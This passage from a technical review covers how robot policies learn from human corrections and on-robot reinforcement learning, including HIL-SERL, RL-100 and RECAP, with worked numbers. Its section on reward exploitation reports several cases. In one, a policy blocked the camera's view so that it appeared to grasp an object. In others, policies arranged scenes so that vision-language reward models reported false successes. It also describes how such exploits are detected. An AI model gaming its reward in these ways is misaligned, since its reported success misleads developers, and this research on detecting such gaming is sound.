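| Segment | Sirius | RLIF |
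|---|---|---|
| 0–6 s: robot picks up and carries the plug | Copy, with reduced weight | Reward 0 |
| 6–8 s: plug tilts and jams | Ignore (15 actions) | Reward 0, then −1 for the last action |
| 8–13 s: person straightens and inserts the plug | Copy, with increased weight | Reward 0 |
| 13–15 s: robot lets go and withdraws | Copy, with reduced weight | Reward 0 |

HG-DAgger would keep only the segment from 8 to 13 seconds.

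Suppose the plug tilted because the robot had gripped it off-centre at second 3. Sirius ignores only the last two seconds before the takeover, so it trains the policy to repeat the bad grip. RLIF can trace the problem further back because its value function learns from many episodes which actions tend to end in a takeover. If an off-centre grip always led to a takeover five seconds later, and each step of delay reduced the penalty by 1%, the grip would have a value of about −0.69, compared with 0 for a centred grip that never led to a takeover. The policy would then learn to grip the plug in the middle, provided the robot had tried both grips often enough for the difference to show.

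The methods also differ in how they use the person's five-second correction. Sirius trains the policy to reproduce it, including any fumbling. RLIF uses it as experience of what those movements lead to, and the policy can still find a better way to move the plug.

### How corrections go wrong

The supervisor in this example reacted within two seconds. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested takeovers at other times, using a program in place of a person. In one simulated task, a robot had to take an object lying in an unfamiliar position out of a drawer. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the program took over at the start and 78% when it took over at step 80, although both policies trained on the same number of expert actions. When the takeover is early, much of the data covers things the policy can already do.

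Taking over too late can be worse than not using takeovers at all. Zhao and colleagues also tested a rule that waited for signs of failure before taking over, as a stand-in for a human supervisor. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, these late takeovers produced a worse policy than the same amount of expert data from complete demonstrations in the new conditions. By the time of the takeover, the robot had often already made mistakes, so the data showed how to recover from them rather than how to do the difficult step. However, an attentive person may well react sooner than this rule, and late takeovers did better than complete demonstrations in the team's test on a real robot.

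One method adjusts the robot's threshold for requesting help after each takeover. The robot asks earlier next time if the expert first had to reverse its last movement, and later if the policy would have done the same as the expert. This method had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations tested.

Handing control to the operator can also spoil the data. With a robot hand, the operator's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's at takeover, so the robot's fingers jump to match and the recording begins with a movement unrelated to the task. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) first return the robot to a position from before the failure. They then show the operator both hand poses to line up, and blend in the operator's commands over two seconds.

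Operators are also inconsistent. One may pull a jammed plug straight out while another wiggles it free. Jiang and colleagues found that timing varies too, and under Sirius each unnecessary takeover deletes two seconds of good robot behaviour. *BEE* (2026) handles differences in the corrections themselves by training a model to predict how people would correct a given action and how much those corrections would vary. The policy then has to stay close to the human corrections where they agree, such as on the height of a plug, and has more freedom where they don't. BEE averaged 91.2% success, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. Those methods differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of allowing for inconsistency.

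Some recoveries are too hard for the policy to learn. An expert may free a tangled shirt with a precise movement that appears only once or twice in the training data. Hu and colleagues therefore require operators to return the robot to a familiar position before completing the current step, and to end the episode once that step is done. Returning to a familiar position takes less precision than completing the step from an unfamiliar one, so the policy needs fewer examples to learn it. Once the policy can do this, it can also retry a failed step. If each try independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 94%.

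With about five hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. Earlier work on a similar task reached 75% with about 89 hours. The robots and set-ups differed, so the comparison with HG-DAgger in the same laboratory is more informative. The new rules also did consistently better in that comparison. Successful attempts took longer because many included a retry.

A correction can also depend on information that the robot doesn't have, such as a view from the side of the table or the feel of a part catching on an edge. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) lets people adjust the robot's movement while the policy keeps running, and trains a small second policy to add similar adjustments, with force measurements among its inputs. This worked better than the same design without force measurements.

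Finally, developers can give corrections too much weight. If interventions make up 1% of the recordings but half of the training, each one is used 50 times as often as it would be without the extra weight. A policy trained so heavily on the same few corrections might start straightening plugs that are already straight. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, success rose as interventions approached half of the training and fell beyond that. The researchers suggest that too high a share leaves too little variety in the training data. The best share probably differs between tasks, so developers should test several. The second policy in *Compliant Residual DAgger* also reduces the risk, because the original policy stays unchanged.

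### How much corrections have improved recent policies

*Recova* (2026) reports one of the largest recent gains. Retraining on corrections raised average success on four real tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box, from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding separately trained recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. In a task that involved drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes is a small sample, and a policy that needed a takeover in a third of its episodes would still complete seven without one about one time in 17.

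Human corrections also improve large pretrained models. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained a VLA that controls an arm and hand, sampling the corrected segments more often than the rest. They report success rates 25% higher on average than after training on fixed data alone. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), success at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% when the amount of recovery data doubled, and to 70% when it doubled again.

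The highest success rates come from narrow tasks. *PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports 57 successes in 60 attempts across three real tasks after demonstrations and DAgger corrections. Reinforcement learning then raised this only to 58 but cut the time per successful attempt by roughly 40% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues' robot hands succeeded in all 20 attempts at each of five tasks, after the team added reinforcement learning wherever corrections left systematic failures. Each task took about 30 seconds, and the team did not try to cover new surroundings. These results show that corrections can make a robot reliable at a particular job in a particular place, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Later sections cover methods such as RECAP, which trains large models on corrections and the robot's own successes and failures.

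Corrections also take people's time, which several groups are trying to reduce. *RoboPrompt* (2026) replaces full takeovers with occasional steering. With π0.5 as the policy, success on three real tasks rose in each round, while steering fell or stayed about the same. *ARMADA* (2025) uses an automatic failure detector to decide when to call a person. Over two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA's rate started higher because the system rewinds the robot before a correction. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) goes further by having AI coding agents build the expert that demonstrates each correction.

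## Training one task by reinforcement learning on the robot

Corrections teach a policy to do roughly what the operator would have done. With reinforcement learning, a robot can also find faster or more reliable motions that nobody showed it, but it has to practise, and practice on real hardware used to take too long. An untrained policy moves almost at random. If it is rewarded only for finishing the task, it learns nothing until it finishes once by luck. If random motion plugged in a cable once in 10,000 attempts of ten seconds each, the first reward would take 28 hours of attempts on average. Someone would also have to unplug or reposition the cable between attempts, and the robot might well break the socket before it succeeded.

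Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024; published in Science Robotics in 2025) describe HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The system trained policies for most of its tasks in one to two and a half hours. It still depends on human help, and it never succeeded when the team ran it on three of the tasks without demonstrations or corrections.

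### What made practice on hardware faster

Much of the saving comes from off-policy learning, in which the algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. The buffer can hold experience from any source, including human demonstrations, so the algorithm can have examples of success from the start instead of having to find one by luck.

HIL-SERL also benefits from pretrained vision. It processes camera images with a small network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, so the robot can use its limited practice to learn the task instead of learning to recognise edges and shapes.

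The last component is a low-level controller that limits how hard the robot can push. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a target position for the robot's hand. The controller runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the hand towards that target like a damped spring, so the force grows with the distance to the target. A half-trained policy may choose a target five centimetres below the surface of a circuit board, which would produce a damaging force. The controller therefore caps the distance it uses to calculate the force. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a cap of five millimetres (invented figures), the spring force could not exceed 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Damping adds some force, which the cap also limits. Limiting the force lets the policy try random actions near delicate parts.

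*SERL* (2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, had most of these components but learned only from demonstrations and the robot's own practice. HIL-SERL adds human corrections during training.

### How HIL-SERL trains a policy

One of its tasks is to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The robot starts with the card in its gripper. Too much force tilts the card, and too little leaves it half inserted. Training goes as follows:

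1. Choose the cameras and crop their images to the relevant area. For the memory card, the team used two cameras on the robot's wrist.
2. Train a success detector. A person steers the robot through the task and marks the images in which the card is fully inserted. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else are usually enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes.
3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
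4. Let the robot practise. The reward is 1 when the detector classifies the current image as a success and 0 otherwise. A person watches, and takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo.
5. Update the policy on the stored data while the robot works, and send it the new version at regular intervals.
6. Return the robot and the parts to a slightly different starting position, by script or by hand, and try again.

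The system keeps two buffers. The demonstration buffer holds the recordings from step 3 and all the human corrections. The practice buffer holds what the policy did and a second copy of the corrections. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer, because in a single pool the robot's clumsy early attempts would far outnumber the demonstrations. The memory-card policy, for example, trained on 32,000 steps of practice. If its 20 demonstrations had 80 steps each, they would make up less than 5% of a batch drawn from a single pool.

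### The critic and the actor

HIL-SERL trains two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic is a value function that also takes an action as input: Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s and then continues with the current policy. For each stored step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

y = r + γ E[Q̄(s′, a′)].

The terms are:

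- r is the reward for the step, as given by the success detector.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It was 0.97 for the memory card, so each step of delay costs 3%.
- s′ is the situation after the step.
- a′ is an action that the current policy might choose in s′, and E is the average over those choices.
- Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly than the critic itself. Without the copy, every update would also move the target.

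The critic's loss is the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target y. When the card goes in, the attempt ends and the target is 1. Over many updates, the reward spreads backwards through the attempt, so the target becomes about 0.97 one step earlier, about 0.94 two steps earlier, and so on.

Discounting also rewards speed. On this task, HIL-SERL takes 4.8 seconds on average to complete an insertion, and the imitation baseline takes 8.3 seconds. At ten steps a second, an insertion that takes 4.8 seconds has a value of about 0.23 at the start, and one that takes 8.3 seconds has about 0.08. The faster insertion's value is almost three times as high, although the reward itself has no term for time.

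The method is off-policy because a′, the action in the target, comes from the current policy, even if a person was controlling the robot when it recorded the step. As with RLIF, the policy therefore doesn't have to copy a clumsy correction.

The actor's update makes actions with a high Q more likely. It also includes a bonus for varied actions, so that the policy keeps exploring, and the algorithm adjusts the size of this bonus automatically. The gripper has only a few options, such as opening and closing, so a separate critic scores each option and the robot takes the one with the highest score.

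Corrections are most frequent at the start and become rarer as the policy improves. In Luo and colleagues' plots, the share of time under human control, averaged over 20 episodes, eventually falls to zero. The team also tested each finished policy, which matters because falling intervention counts can be misleading.

They warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this makes the critic overestimate the policy's chances of success, especially early in training. If the policy jams the card and a person frees it and pushes it in, the attempt ends in success, and some of the credit spreads back to the actions that caused the jam. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) learns a model of normal progress from demonstrations and uses it to find segments like the jam and reduce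 their credit. It also trains the policy directly towards the human corrections. Together, these changes raised average success on five real tasks by 24.5%. RLIF avoids the problem by penalising the action that led to the takeover.

### Results against imitation

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies, several of them for parts of a longer assembly. Each succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. The table shows how long training took and compares the policies with others trained by imitation.

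| Task | Training time | Imitation: success | Imitation: time per task | HIL-SERL: time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Install solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
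| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit car dashboard (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand over object (two arms) | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip block from Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

On average, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time and took 5.4 seconds, while imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds. For the first ten tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human correction, so extra human help doesn't explain the difference. Corrections were impractical for the last two tasks, so the baselines were trained to imitate 50 and 200 demonstrations.

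A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% on any one task. The team also chained the three shelf policies, with scripted movements in between and up to two tries per step. The chained policies assembled the whole shelf in 10 in 10 attempts, compared with 1 in 10 for the imitation policies.

With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the system succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task, none at the dashboard task and all at flipping the object. Corrections apparently matter most where a small misalignment leaves the robot stuck. Flipping takes only a few seconds, and the robot could learn it from its own results. The imitation policy did no better at flipping with more demonstrations, succeeding in 47% of attempts with 20 and 46% with 200.

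Luo and colleagues attribute the reliability to practice at positions around the path to the goal. They mapped the positions that the robot visited while learning to insert the card. As training went on, these formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes of action made a large difference to the critic's score, and the policy had learned which errors it had to correct. With HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more spread out. The explanation fits the results, but a map from one task doesn't prove it.

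### Reliability at one workstation

The team also disturbed the robots on purpose. They moved the motherboard during an insertion, bent and shifted the timing belt, and forced grippers open so that the robots dropped what they were holding. The policies followed the moving slot, picked the parts up again and finished the job. They could follow the slot partly because they receive the hand's position relative to its starting point, which varies between attempts, so they can't memorise where the slot is in the room. The videos show that the policies can recover, but the team gave no counts of how often they do.

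None of these experiments tested the robot in a new place. Luo and colleagues varied the robot's starting position by four centimetres and six degrees for the memory card, by at most eight centimetres on any task, and not at all on three tasks. They say that they neither varied the conditions extensively nor tested generalisation in unstructured environments. Their results therefore apply to one robot with fixed cameras, working on parts placed where the policy expects them.

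For many factories that is enough, because the workstation looks the same every day. A business that sets up a second workstation could repeat the procedure there by collecting a few minutes of images for the detector, recording some demonstrations and supervising an hour or two of practice. A robot in a home would meet new conditions far too often to be retrained this way each time.

Longer tasks are harder to learn, even at a fixed workstation. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.05 when it is 100 steps away and less than a millionth when it is 500 steps away. Developers can raise the factor, but the reward still has to spread back through hundreds of estimates, each with its own error. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues found that HIL-SERL failed to learn to insert an Ethernet plug. Their robot ran at 50 steps a second, so the hard part of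 a task took 250 to 1,000 steps. Most of HIL-SERL's original tasks limited each attempt to 100 to 200 steps. Their own method chooses ten actions at a time, so it makes a tenth as many decisions. In *VLA-Precision* (2026), HIL-SERL averaged 2.8% on nine chemistry tasks that were longer than its original ones and had more varied starting positions. Both teams were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully, although two of HIL-SERL's inventors also worked on the Ethernet test. Still, HIL-SERL's perfect scores clearly don't carry over to every task.

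### RL-100 and the results of 2026

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) took on longer and messier tasks, including folding towels and boxes, pouring, and loading an orange juicer. They start with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. Most of the reinforcement learning then happens offline, between batches of practice. The algorithm keeps a change to the policy only if a learned model of the task predicts an improvement of at least 5%. The robot practises with the improved policy, the new recordings are added to the old ones, and the cycle repeats. A short final period of on-policy practice deals with the remaining failures.

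The average success rate rose from 67.8% after imitation to 91.8% after the offline stage and 100% at the end of training. The often-quoted total of 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts combines eight tasks and two versions of the final policy, with 50 to 250 attempts for each combination. For seven of the eight tasks, a person decided during training whether each attempt had succeeded, so the policy could not earn reward by exploiting an automatic detector's errors.

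Lei and colleagues also tested their policies under changed conditions, which Luo and colleagues did not. Without retraining, the policies succeeded 90% of the time on average across six changes, including pouring water instead of nuts (90%), folding a towel of an unfamiliar shape (80%) and pushing a block among distracting objects (80%). When people interfered with the task by pushing and pulling, the average was 96%. After one to three hours of extra training, the success rate was 100% with a different towel and a new arrangement of bowling pins, but only 60% with a new container for pouring. A policy that never failed under its usual conditions can therefore fail one time in five or more after a modest change, and a few hours of training under the new conditions doesn't always fix this.

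The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. This was a real deployment in a new place, but by the rule of three, a run that short is compatible with an average of one failure every two hours and twenty minutes.

In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) report the year's strongest result. They start from π0.5, and if the model does badly on a task, they first train it on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. It then practises with human corrections, much as in HIL-SERL. The final policy succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each of eight tasks, such as threading a string of lights or putting a flower in a wine bottle.

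| | HIL-SERL | RL-100 | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No trained policy | Diffusion policy trained on demonstrations | π0.5, about 40% success or better |
| Who or what judges success in training | Image classifier on most tasks | A person on most tasks | Written rules |
| Practice per task | About 1 hour on average | About 11 hours on average | 19 minutes on average |
| Test attempts per task | 100 | 50 to 300 | 30 |
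| Failures in the main tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The practice times count only recorded robot activity. For HIL-SERL, they are the number of steps divided by the rate of ten per second, and the full sessions took longer because of resets and pauses. We can't tell from the table which algorithm is best, because the tasks differ too, but the results suggest that starting from a capable pretrained model saves a lot of practice. EXPO-FT has the weakest test of the three, since 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 88% on any one task.

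Other recent systems come close. The method in *VLA-Precision*, which also starts from a pretrained model, succeeded in 177 of 180 attempts at its chemistry tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a direct successor to HIL-SERL, reached success rates between 91.7% and 100% on five tasks. There is less evidence on whether practice at one workstation helps elsewhere. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, an account of its own training system, the company Humanoid reports that robots that practised with one type of object also improved on objects they had never handled. If other groups confirm this, practice at one workstation would be more useful than the single-task tests suggest.

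### How a policy can exploit its reward

A policy trained this way learns to do whatever earns the reward. If the detector sometimes classifies a failure as a success, the policy can learn to produce that kind of failure, which is called reward exploitation or reward hacking.

The success detectors in HIL-SERL classified 95% to 99% of test images correctly, but a detector runs at every step, so an attempt of 100 steps gives it 100 chances to be wrong. If it mistook 1% of ordinary images for successes, independently each time, 63% of failed attempts of that length would contain at least one false success. In practice the errors cluster, because similar images get similar scores. This makes a false success less likely on an ordinary attempt, but the detector also mistakes certain positions for successes nearly every time, and a policy that reaches one of them by chance will learn to return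 to it.

Discounting makes this worse. With the discount factor used for the memory card task, a false success after one second is worth 0.74 at the start of the attempt, compared with 0.23 for a real insertion after 4.8 seconds. Training would then favor the false success even if the policy could do the task.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to put corn in a pot. Its reward came from RoboReward, a general-purpose model that scores videos of robot tasks. RoboReward gave high scores to some failures, and the policy learned to drop the corn in the dish rack. People can make the same kind of mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen, from only one angle, and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand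 seemed to be grasping it.

Liang and colleagues built a better reward model, Robometer, by training it on failed attempts as well as successful ones, but this did not end the problem. In simulation, *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on a drawer task with rewards from either Robometer or RoboReward. Success rates rose, but so did the rate at which the robot acted on the wrong object. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not increase. The task and training algorithm were the same, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra failures.

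### Finding and fixing exploitation

These results mean that a rising success rate doesn't rule out exploitation. Developers also need to count failures by type and check whether any type is becoming more common. The clearest sign of exploitation is a growing difference between the detector's labels and a person's. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), some policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini models earned high progress scores while their true success rate stayed near zero. Some had learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model confidently reported success. A sudden fall in the time per task is another reason to watch the recordings, since false successes are often quick.

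*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the models that score robot behaviour, says that researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can optimise against such a model before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. It proposes scoring each version of the policy twice, once with the scoring model used in training and once with several others that the policy has never trained on. A real improvement should raise both scores. The check works only if the other scoring models make different mistakes, so it would help to give them another camera angle or a force sensor. Dong and colleagues used a simpler check and had a person judge every test attempt. The rules they used in training could still have gaps. For scooping candy, the rule checks whether the number of candy-coloured pixels in the region above the target container decreases, so candy that spilled over the rim might pass.

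Developers usually fix this by collecting the images that the detector wrongly classified as successes, labeling them as failures and retraining it. Luo and colleagues did this for some of their tasks. Developers must then recalculate the rewards already in the replay buffer, or the critic will keep learning from the old errors.

Adding failures by hand covers only the failures someone has noticed. *SERL* describes an automatic version called VICE, which labels every state the policy visits as a failure and retrains the success detector after each round. A state wrongly scored as a success therefore soon loses its high score. As the policy improves, some of the states it visits are real successes, so the training data must keep enough correctly labelled successes to balance the wrong labels. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) avoids those wrong labels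 by asking a person to label a modest number of selected states during training.

Developers can also make the detector stricter. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on assembly tasks, gives a reward only when the detector's score exceeds 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold misses more real successes, which slows learning, but this usually does less harm than rewarding failed attempts, which teaches the robot the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) added both kinds of error to the reward in an experiment and found that rewarding failures damaged learning much more.

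A success detector that worked well at one workstation may also fail at the next. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on images from roughly ten runs of the task, taken with the same cameras and lighting that the policy used. A new lamp could make an empty slot look full to the detector, and further practice would make the policy worse while its measured success rate rose. Before restarting practice at a new workstation, developers should test the detector on images taken there, including failures that look almost like successes.

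## Improving large pretrained robot policies from their own experience

A robot can adapt a skill it already has to new conditions with far less practice than it would need to learn the skill from scratch. Julian, Swanson and colleagues tested this in *Never Stop Learning* (2020) on a robot arm that picked objects out of a bin. Its policy had learned from about 608,000 grasp attempts and succeeded 86% of the time on a difficult set of test objects. The team then changed the robot or its surroundings until the policy began to fail.

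Mild changes, such as a work surface of another colour, a household lamp, or a gripper mounted 5 centimetres off-centre, made no difference to the policy's performance. It did much worse under a powerful halogen lamp and on a checkerboard surface, where it often tried to grasp the edges of the squares. To adapt the policy, the team let it make up to 800 attempts in each new condition, then continued its training with equal amounts of new and original data. The table shows success rates by the number of new attempts.

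| Condition | None | 25 | 100 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard surface | 50% | 67% | 71% | 90% |
| Halogen lamp | 32% | 23% | 52% | 63% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75% | 93% | 80% | 69% |
| Gripper 10 cm off-centre | 43% | 73% | 60% | 98% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 84% | 89% |

A hundred attempts took about an hour, so the largest datasets took about eight hours each. Policies trained from random parameters on the same 800 attempts never succeeded in three of the six conditions and succeeded at most 37% of the time in the others.

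More data did not always help. With the longer gripper, the policy reached 93% after 25 new attempts but only 69% after 800, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce in the test. The paper's headline figures use the best dataset size for each condition, so they overstate what a developer could expect after choosing a size in advance. Under the halogen lamp and with transparent bottles, none of the dataset sizes brought the policy near its original 86%.

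### Why common reinforcement learning methods fit these models badly

Julian and colleagues' policy was a network that scored possible motions, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. A VLA is harder to improve by trial and error because it has billions of parameters and generates a chunk of actions at a time.

The usual approach is a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage:

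change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The method therefore requires the probability that the policy assigned to each action.

That number is hard to compute for many VLAs because they generate actions by diffusion or a related method called flow matching. In flow matching, developers mix a recorded chunk of actions with random noise and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk. To act, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predictions for a few steps to reach a usable chunk. It can generate good actions this way without calculating how probable they were. To find that probability, developers would have to track how the whole process stretches and squeezes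 the space of possible chunks, which has 480 dimensions for a chunk of 30 steps with 16 numbers per step.

Existing approximations don't solve the problem of old data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far the new policy can move from the one that collected the data. After a few updates, PPO needs data from new attempts, which take seconds to collect in a simulator but longer on a robot.

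Amin and colleagues tried a version of PPO on recorded robot data, using approximate action probabilities. To keep training stable, they had to limit each policy update so tightly that the policy did not perform well. They also tried advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. This method needs no probabilities, but it largely ignores low-advantage data. The resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but was slow. Both methods fell far short of their own method, RECAP, on folding T-shirts and shorts, although all three trained on the same robot data.

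### How RECAP works

RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It trains the policy on good and bad actions alike and adds a label to the input that tells the policy which is which. Amin and colleagues used it to train π∗0.6, a VLA with about five billion parameters, as follows:

1. Train a value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
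2. Train the policy further on demonstrations of the target task, labelling every action positive.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
5. Use it to label the recorded actions positive or negative.
6. Retrain the policy with the labels as part of its input, and return to step 3.

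The model receives the label as a short piece of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", along with its instruction. When the robot is running, the developers always supply the positive label. Using labels avoids the difficulty with probabilities because the policy still learns by ordinary imitation.

The value function estimates how many steps remain before success. It is a smaller vision-language model that receives the same instruction as the policy, so one network can evaluate many tasks. The developers divide its predictions by each task's maximum length so that short and long tasks share a scale. They also train it on some images and text from the web to reduce overfitting.

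To label an action, they compare the predicted number of remaining steps before it with the prediction 50 steps (one second on this robot) later. They set the threshold for a positive label separately for each task, so that about 40% of the robot's own data in each round counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, the demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, so they lower this share to about 10% to favour the actions that make the fastest progress.

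RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that experts are inconsistent and that taking over disrupts the task. The policy can therefore learn an operator's fumbling, as it can with Sirius. Unlike Sirius, RECAP can penalise a mistake made well before the takeover, such as an off-centre grip on a plug that later jams, if the value function has learned that such grips lead to trouble.

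In each round, the developers restart both networks from their pretrained versions and train them on all the data for the task. They found that this prevented the gradual drift that can occur when each round builds on the last.

### Two grasps with different labels

Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle. That mistake later makes it hard for the robot to fit the portafilter into the espresso machine. The numbers below are invented.

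| | Straight grasp | Tilted grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps left before the grasp | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Predicted steps left 50 steps later | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| Advantage | −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = +50 | −50 − 4,200 + 4,000 = −250 |
| Label, if the threshold is +20 | Positive | Negative |

The tilted grasp gets a negative label even if the robot eventually makes the coffee. A grasp that made exactly the expected progress would have an advantage of 0 and also get a negative label, because the threshold is above 0. But if an operator made the tilted grasp during a correction, the label would be positive.

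Now suppose that 30% of the recorded grasps in this situation were straight and 70% were tilted. The value function makes mistakes, so it labels only 80% of the straight grasps positive, along with 10% of the tilted ones. Among the positive examples, the share of straight grasps is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%.

A policy that copied the recordings without labels would choose the straight grasp 30% of the time, compared with about 77% with the positive label.

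Developers can strengthen the effect without further training. During training they leave out the label 30% of the time, so the model also learns how people and robots acted overall. They can then exaggerate the difference the label makes:

new probability ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β.

With β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. With β = 2, the probability of the straight grasp in the example rises to about 96%. Amin and colleagues use moderate values, because high values can push movements to extremes and make the robot too aggressive.

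In theory, this procedure is guaranteed to improve on the recorded behaviour if the advantages are correct. The recordings mix behaviour from demonstrators, operators and older policies, so the guarantee doesn't mean that each round will improve on the last. The policy also can't learn a grasp from the labels if nobody has recorded it. Amin and colleagues describe their approach to exploration as relatively naive, because new solutions come only from randomness in the policy and from operators.

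### What π∗0.6 achieved

The table compares the final policies with the same model trained only on demonstrations, so the gains come from the attempts and corrections on the robot.

| Task and time limit | Data from the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry, 500 s | 450 attempts without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
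| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 attempts without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly, 600 s | Two rounds, each of 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. In its announcement, the company reports a larger gain for espresso, with the success rate more than doubling. If that rate ended above 90%, failures fell at least fivefold.

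Throughput in box assembly fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a developer who judged the method after one round would have abandoned it. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove a specific mistake. They laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The test therefore shows that RECAP can remove a known fault, but it is weaker evidence that the robot can do so without human corrections.

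The team also ran the robots for long periods. π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours according to the paper, or 18 hours (5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.) according to the announcement. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the robots could keep working, but the team didn't report how often they failed. At a 90% success rate, about six of 59 boxes would go wrong.

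### Freezing the model and training a small addition

RECAP takes a lot of robot time and computation. If every attempt at box assembly had lasted the full ten minutes, each round would have taken 160 hours of robot time, and the developers then had to retrain a model with billions of parameters. A less demanding option is to freeze the large model and train a small network that changes its behavior.

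In residual reinforcement learning, the small network adds a correction to each action:

executed action = frozen policy's action + correction.

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) uses this method with a frozen imitation policy. The small network needs access only to the large policy's output, so it works with any kind of model. The developers also limit the size of the corrections, which makes exploration safer on a real robot. They used the method to train a humanoid with five-fingered hands entirely in the real world, which they believe nobody had done before.

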